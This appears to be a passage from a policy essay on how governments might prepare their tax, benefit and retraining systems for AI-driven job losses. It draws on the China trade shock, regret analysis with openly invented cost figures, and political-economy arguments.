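Job losses affect a budget almost immediately, because employers stop sending in payroll and income tax for the workers they lay off and the government starts paying benefits. Taxes on the resulting profits take longer to arrive, because companies can deduct the cost of new equipment first and shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell. If AI drove up share prices and owners held on to their shares, private wealth could grow enormously with little additional tax revenue.

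Borrowing could cover the delay, but Barhoumi and colleagues explain that if investors expect AI to speed up growth, they may demand higher interest rates before productivity improves. For a government that owes 100 percent of GDP, each additional percentage point of interest eventually costs 1 percent of GDP a year. A country that buys its AI from abroad could face higher rates without the faster growth. In April 2026, though, Barhoumi and colleagues saw little sign in interest rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon.

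If the growth arrives, it will make borrowing much easier. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, GDP grows by about 15 percent a year by 2030. At that rate, a government with debt of 101 percent of GDP could run a deficit of about 14 percent of GDP without increasing its debt ratio. The current US deficit of roughly 6 percent and the 9 percent transfer add up to 15 percent, so a small tax increase would cover the difference while such growth lasted. With growth of 5 percent, the same government could run a deficit of only about 5 percent, less than the current US deficit. For a few years, then, the extreme case might be easier to finance than "so-so" AI, provided that lenders believed the boom would continue and higher interest payments did not offset the benefit.

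The United States has done little to prepare its tax system for either case. In July 2026, Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress dealing with AI's effects on federal taxes and spending.

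## What it costs to wait or to prepare for the wrong case

A government that makes no preparations for AI saves money if the disruption is mild. If the disruption is major, officials have to design programs, hire staff and find revenue while millions of people are already losing income. If a government prepares for major disruption that never comes, taxpayers may fund a response they didn't need. AI Frontiers warns that governments could bring on debt crises and inflation by borrowing against AI growth that fails to arrive. Governments that plan for modest growth could face mass displacement and political instability.

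In the 1960s the United States prepared, on a small scale, for a disruption that did not come. Congress began funding retraining in 1962, largely because it feared that automation would cause lasting unemployment. By 1966 unemployment had fallen below 4 percent, but the classrooms and instructors were still useful, and the program increasingly served poor people with little work experience. A decade of borrowing to pay for a basic income would be harder to redirect. At 3 percent of GDP a year, it would add roughly 30 percent of GDP to the national debt, before accounting for interest and economic growth.

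### Reasons to wait

Dynan and colleagues see better targeting as an important advantage of waiting. Once legislators know whom AI has harmed, they can design help for those people. If AI mainly kept graduates out of their first jobs, for example, extra retraining for 50-year-olds would not help those graduates.

Some early decisions are also hard to undo. Democracy Journal cites predictions from a decade ago that radiologists would be obsolete by now. A country that had closed its radiology courses in response would be short of specialists who take many years to train. Martha Gimbel makes a similar objection to ambitious new programs in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. Even a seemingly simple UBI would require officials to settle contested questions about eligibility, delivery and oversight for a shock whose form nobody knows.

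Waiting works only if governments can act soon after the evidence arrives. Dynan and colleagues doubt this, because collecting and analyzing data takes time, and legislators then need time to agree. Several calm years could also end abruptly, since AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. According to Fathom's *The Future of Work*, it should start to become clear in 2027 and 2028 which scenario has arrived. But the necessary institutions take years to build, so some responses could already be years late by then.

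### The China trade shock

The best-known example of a late response is the one to the surge in Chinese exports to the United States in the early 2000s. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that the surge eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in such jobs. The loss was modest nationally but severe in places that made furniture, textiles or home electronics. Economists had expected some workers there to struggle, but the adjustment was much slower and harsher than they had predicted.

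By 2013, the affected areas had gained as many jobs outside manufacturing as they had lost in factories. Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers, so an official who counted only local jobs could have wrongly concluded that those workers had recovered. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) finds that the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs. About two thirds of the employment growth was in the bottom third of the earnings distribution, much of it in shops, restaurants and health care. People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 became less likely to move away. Most stayed in manufacturing until retirement, with weaker pay growth, while others left the labor force.

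Public help reached few of these workers. Trade Adjustment Assistance covered about 130,000 people a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). At that rate, the program would have covered about 900,000 people in seven years, including those who lost jobs to imports from countries other than China. Congress did not open the program to service workers until 2009, after the height of the shock.

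Yet the United States entered the China shock with a program designed for this purpose, which Congress had created in 1962. Over about the next six years, officials received 26 applications and approved none, because the rules were strict and officials interpreted them even more strictly. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent in the following two years under a new administration that wanted to end the program. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative money every year, so they could not build up a permanent staff.

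Leibenluft adds that politicians used the program as an excuse to avoid trade measures that might have prevented some of the job losses. A small program can therefore do harm if it makes a government feel prepared. The China shock is a good argument for acting early, but it also shows that a small program may not grow when people need it.

### Comparing three choices

Suppose a government can wait, start a small program that it can enlarge later, or build a full program now. The figures below are invented yearly costs, in percent of GDP, and include public spending and the harm that the program fails to prevent. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for the case that occurs.

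| Choice | Cost, mild case | Cost, major case | Regret, mild case | Regret, major case | Expected cost at a 20 percent chance of the major case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Small program | 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Full program now | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 |

Expected cost weights each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the chance of the major case, the three expected costs are:

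- wait: 10*p*
- small program: 0.2 + 5.8*p*
- full program now: 3 + *p*

If *p*, the probability of the major case, is between about 5 and 58 percent, the small program is cheaper than either waiting or the full program. Someone who thinks the major case has a 10 percent chance and someone who thinks it has a 50 percent chance could therefore both choose the small program.

A government that can't estimate *p* at all could instead choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. This is again the small program, whose maximum regret is 2, compared with 3 for the full program and 6 for waiting. Climate researchers use this method because they disagree about which economic models to trust. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 model structures and finds that the method favors faster emissions cuts.

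When planners minimize maximum regret, an unlikely case can decide the result. Suppose someone adds a catastrophe in which waiting costs 40, the small program 30 and the full program 15. The small program's maximum regret rises to 15, while the full program's stays at 3. Planners would now choose the full program, even if the catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance. The method avoids arguments about probabilities, but planners have to settle which cases to include.

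In the United States, the small program, at 0.2 percent of GDP, would cost about $60 billion a year, nearly 90 times the $700 million starting budget of the proposed Automation Adjustment Assistance. A $700 million program would cost very little in the mild case, but in the major case it would probably do much less than the example assumes.

### The value of deciding later

Option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning more. Suppose a full program costs 3 percent of GDP and would prevent harm worth either 2 or 4 percent, with equal odds. Starting now gains nothing on average. A government that could first learn how large the harm would be would start the program only in the worse case, gaining 1 percent of GDP half the time, or 0.5 percent on average. If the harm were either 0 or 6 percent, starting now would still gain nothing on average, but deciding later would gain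 1.5 percent.

Greater uncertainty strengthens the case against a large, irreversible commitment, but not necessarily the case for doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) proves both points in a model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI. When outcomes become more spread out around the same average, waiting becomes more valuable, and so does a small pilot with limited potential losses, while the value of a full commitment stays the same.

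The reasoning applies only partly to governments. A company can expand a successful pilot when its managers choose to, while a government may need a new law, a budget and thousands of staff to do the same. Deciding later also has no benefit if the program would be much less effective by then.

Better information can reduce these costs. In the table's example, with a 20 percent chance of the major case, a government that knew which case was coming would pay nothing in the mild case and 4 percent of GDP in the major one, or 0.8 percent on average. The small program costs 1.36 percent on average, so certainty would be worth 0.56 percent of GDP, or more than $170 billion a year. No survey can provide certainty, but even a thousandth of that amount is several times the $20 million a year that the House bill on AI taxes would spend on labor statistics.

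### If the small program grows too slowly

If the small program expands too late to help many people, its cost in the major case might be 9 instead of 6. It would then have the lowest expected cost only when the chance of the major case is between about 17 and 36 percent. At 10 percent, waiting has a slightly lower expected cost. The small program's maximum regret also rises to 5, so the full program has the smallest maximum regret. The speed of expansion can therefore matter as much as the odds of the major case.

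Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models why expanding retraining might fail when governments can't instantly add instructors, course places and counselors. The model compares two paths on which AI eventually automates the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slower path, and 4.4 years on the faster one. The retraining system can handle 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, which equals the peak rate of displacement on the slower path. On the faster path, displacement peaks at more than three times that rate.

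Workers then wait longer for training. Those who finish arrive in the growing sectors at about the same time, which lowers wages there. The share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labor force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent. Each extra person in the queue also delays everyone else. In the paper's main case, one more displaced worker at the peak costs the others a combined 1.29 years of average earnings.

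Faster adoption can still be worthwhile because people enjoy the productivity gains sooner. For that to happen, AI would have to raise labor productivity by 7.2 percent in total, or by 12 percent if the calculation gives no value to time outside work. With the largest retraining capacity Levy Yeyati considers, a gain of 3.4 percent is enough. Building capacity in advance therefore reduces the losses from rapid adoption, although the model can't be used to estimate how much a government would have to spend on it.

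Cash is much easier to scale up than training, because an agency with a working payment system can double payments without hiring twice as many people. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI policy, calls infrastructure for scaling up assistance a potentially "low-risk, high-reward option", a description that fits payment systems best. A government with little money would do well to start with whatever takes longest, such as training instructors and hiring permanent staff for local employment offices.

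### Measures that help in one case and harm in another

If the wrong case arrives, some measures do harm as well as waste money. Anthropic acknowledges that this is true of support that strengthens the link between jobs and income.

The link between jobs and benefits is already strong in the United States. Dynan and colleagues note that mass job losses would deprive many families of health insurance, because they get it through an employer. People who went years without work would also receive smaller Social Security pensions. The insurance link grew out of temporary limits on wage increases during the Second World War, which led employers to compete for workers by offering health coverage instead. The controls ended soon after the war, but workers and employers had come to rely on the arrangement.

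| Measure | If jobs soon return | If demand for labor stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credits for keeping staff | Preserve jobs and skills that firms will need again | Pay for unneeded roles and miss people without a job |
| Wage insurance | Encourages a quick return to work | Pays nothing to people who can't find work |
| Borrowing to fund benefits | Supports spending until the recovery | Adds to the debt every year |
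| Earlier retirement | Removes experienced workers whom employers want back | Frees some jobs for others |
| Universal basic income | Goes mostly to people who still have wages | Reaches people whom other programs miss |

A government can reduce these conflicts by attaching benefits to people instead of jobs. It could give people pension credits for time spent looking for work, or let them keep their health coverage after a layoff. Few people would use these rights in the mild case, so they would cost little, and spending would rise automatically in the major case. This is safer than starting a small program and hoping a later legislature will enlarge it.

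Borrowing is harder to plan because officials may not know for some time whether a shock is temporary. Anthropic adds that if displacement coincided with inflation or a fiscal crisis, governments might have to rely on measures that need no new spending, such as regulatory changes or requirements to buy private insurance.

### Whether concentrated wealth could block later reform

Waiting would do more harm if it also removed some policy options. Dynan and colleagues warn that if nearly all the gains from AI go to wealthy owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block reform before the evidence for it is conclusive. The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2025) writes that capital is already harder to tax than labor, partly because its ownership is concentrated among politically powerful people and partly because it can move abroad.

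The 1930s give some reason to doubt that the wealthy can always block higher taxes. Congress raised the top US income tax rate from 25 to 79 percent that decade, although a small group of people owned much of the country's wealth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that billionaires should support a well-designed progressive tax because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". But employers in the 1930s needed workers, who could strike. If machines did most of the work, wealthy owners would have less to fear from the public.

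If the warning about political capture is right, it is a weak argument for a small program, because owners who could block a late response could also keep a small program from growing. Suppose this raises the costs in the major case to 15 for waiting and 14 for the small program. The small program then has the lowest expected cost only when the chance of the major case is between about 17 and 22 percent, and above that range the full program does. People who fear political capture should therefore prefer measures that are large from the start or hard to reverse.

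Public ownership of shares may be hard to reverse. Dynan and colleagues point out that selling a public stake would face larger political and legal obstacles than cutting a tax rate. Politicians could still cut the dividend, as Alaska's governor did in 2016. The same obstacles would also make a badly designed fund harder to undo.

### When many workers, but not most, lose their jobs

Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, argues that the hardest case politically may lie between mild and major disruption. In *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (Chicago Booth, with contributions from Akhil Rajan; first published by Project Syndicate in March 2026), he sees no easy public response to unemployment that is "large scale but not universal".

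If AI displaced almost everyone, a government could pay everyone without asking why a particular person had no job. If it displaced very few people, existing benefits would probably be enough. In between, officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. Rajan expects governments to avoid that decision by supporting all unemployed people generously. But many jobs would still need human workers, and generous benefits would make those jobs harder to fill.

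Someone who receives $500 a week in benefits and is offered a 40-hour job at $600 a week would gain only $100 by taking it, or $2.50 an hour. Employers would have to offer more, and some would create fewer jobs. If the worker could keep half the benefit for a while, the gain would be $350, or $8.75 an hour. This would encourage people to take jobs, but it would also mean paying the half-benefit to people who would have taken one anyway.

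Moderate job losses also create a voting problem, because the bill for supporting displaced workers is noticeable but the recipients are too few to win a vote on their own. Suppose each displaced worker receives $30,000 a year, paid for by the people who still have jobs. If 1 worker in 100 loses a job, the others pay about $300 each. If 10 do, the others pay about $3,300 each, and the recipients are still a small minority. If 60 do, the recipients are the majority, but people with jobs could no longer pay for the program without help from taxes on capital.

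In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, discusses how even a fairly small rise in unemployment caused by AI could transform national politics, particularly if AI agents take over junior office work. In *Threading the Needle*, he expects AI's effects on work to look normal before they look existential, so political pressure could build after the best time to prepare has passed.

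Political pressure also doesn't guarantee useful policy. The China shock helped right-wing Republicans win seats in the affected areas, often from moderate Democrats, and tariffs followed in 2018 and 2019. Autor and colleagues report that the tariffs raised consumer prices without producing the promised factory jobs. In a 2019 poll, 37 percent of Republican voters agreed that tariffs hurt the United States more than China, yet 80 percent supported them. Voters angry about AI might prefer a ban on data centers to better unemployment benefits, even if the ban saved few jobs.

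Practical help for people who lose their jobs may soften the political reaction. Leibenluft describes research by the political scientist Yotam Margalit on the 2004 election, which found that voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had rejected more applications for trade assistance. In another study, counties where officials approved a larger share of applications gave Donald Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016. Places with high and low approval rates may differ in other ways, so these studies are suggestive at best.

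Leibenluft, like Gimbel, puts better support for all displaced workers ahead of special programs for those displaced by AI. This approach could attract more votes, because people who expect to keep their jobs through the AI transition might still lose them in an ordinary recession.

The price of AI will affect how much governments can raise in taxes and how much firms can spend on expansion. In one of Rajan's scenarios, a few dominant companies charge high prices and keep most of the gains, which gives governments large profits to tax but leaves other firms with less money to expand. In the other, which he considers more likely, competition keeps AI cheap. Firms cut prices and sell more, which creates jobs elsewhere and lets displaced workers buy more with their savings. Governments could help keep AI cheap by regulating its price or refusing to protect developers from companies that copy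 their models.

Cheap AI has drawbacks as well. It could speed up the replacement of workers, and it might leave AI companies with profits too small to repay the debts they took on to build data centers. A government counting on taxes from those companies to support displaced workers would then lose revenue just as a financial crisis put more people out of work.
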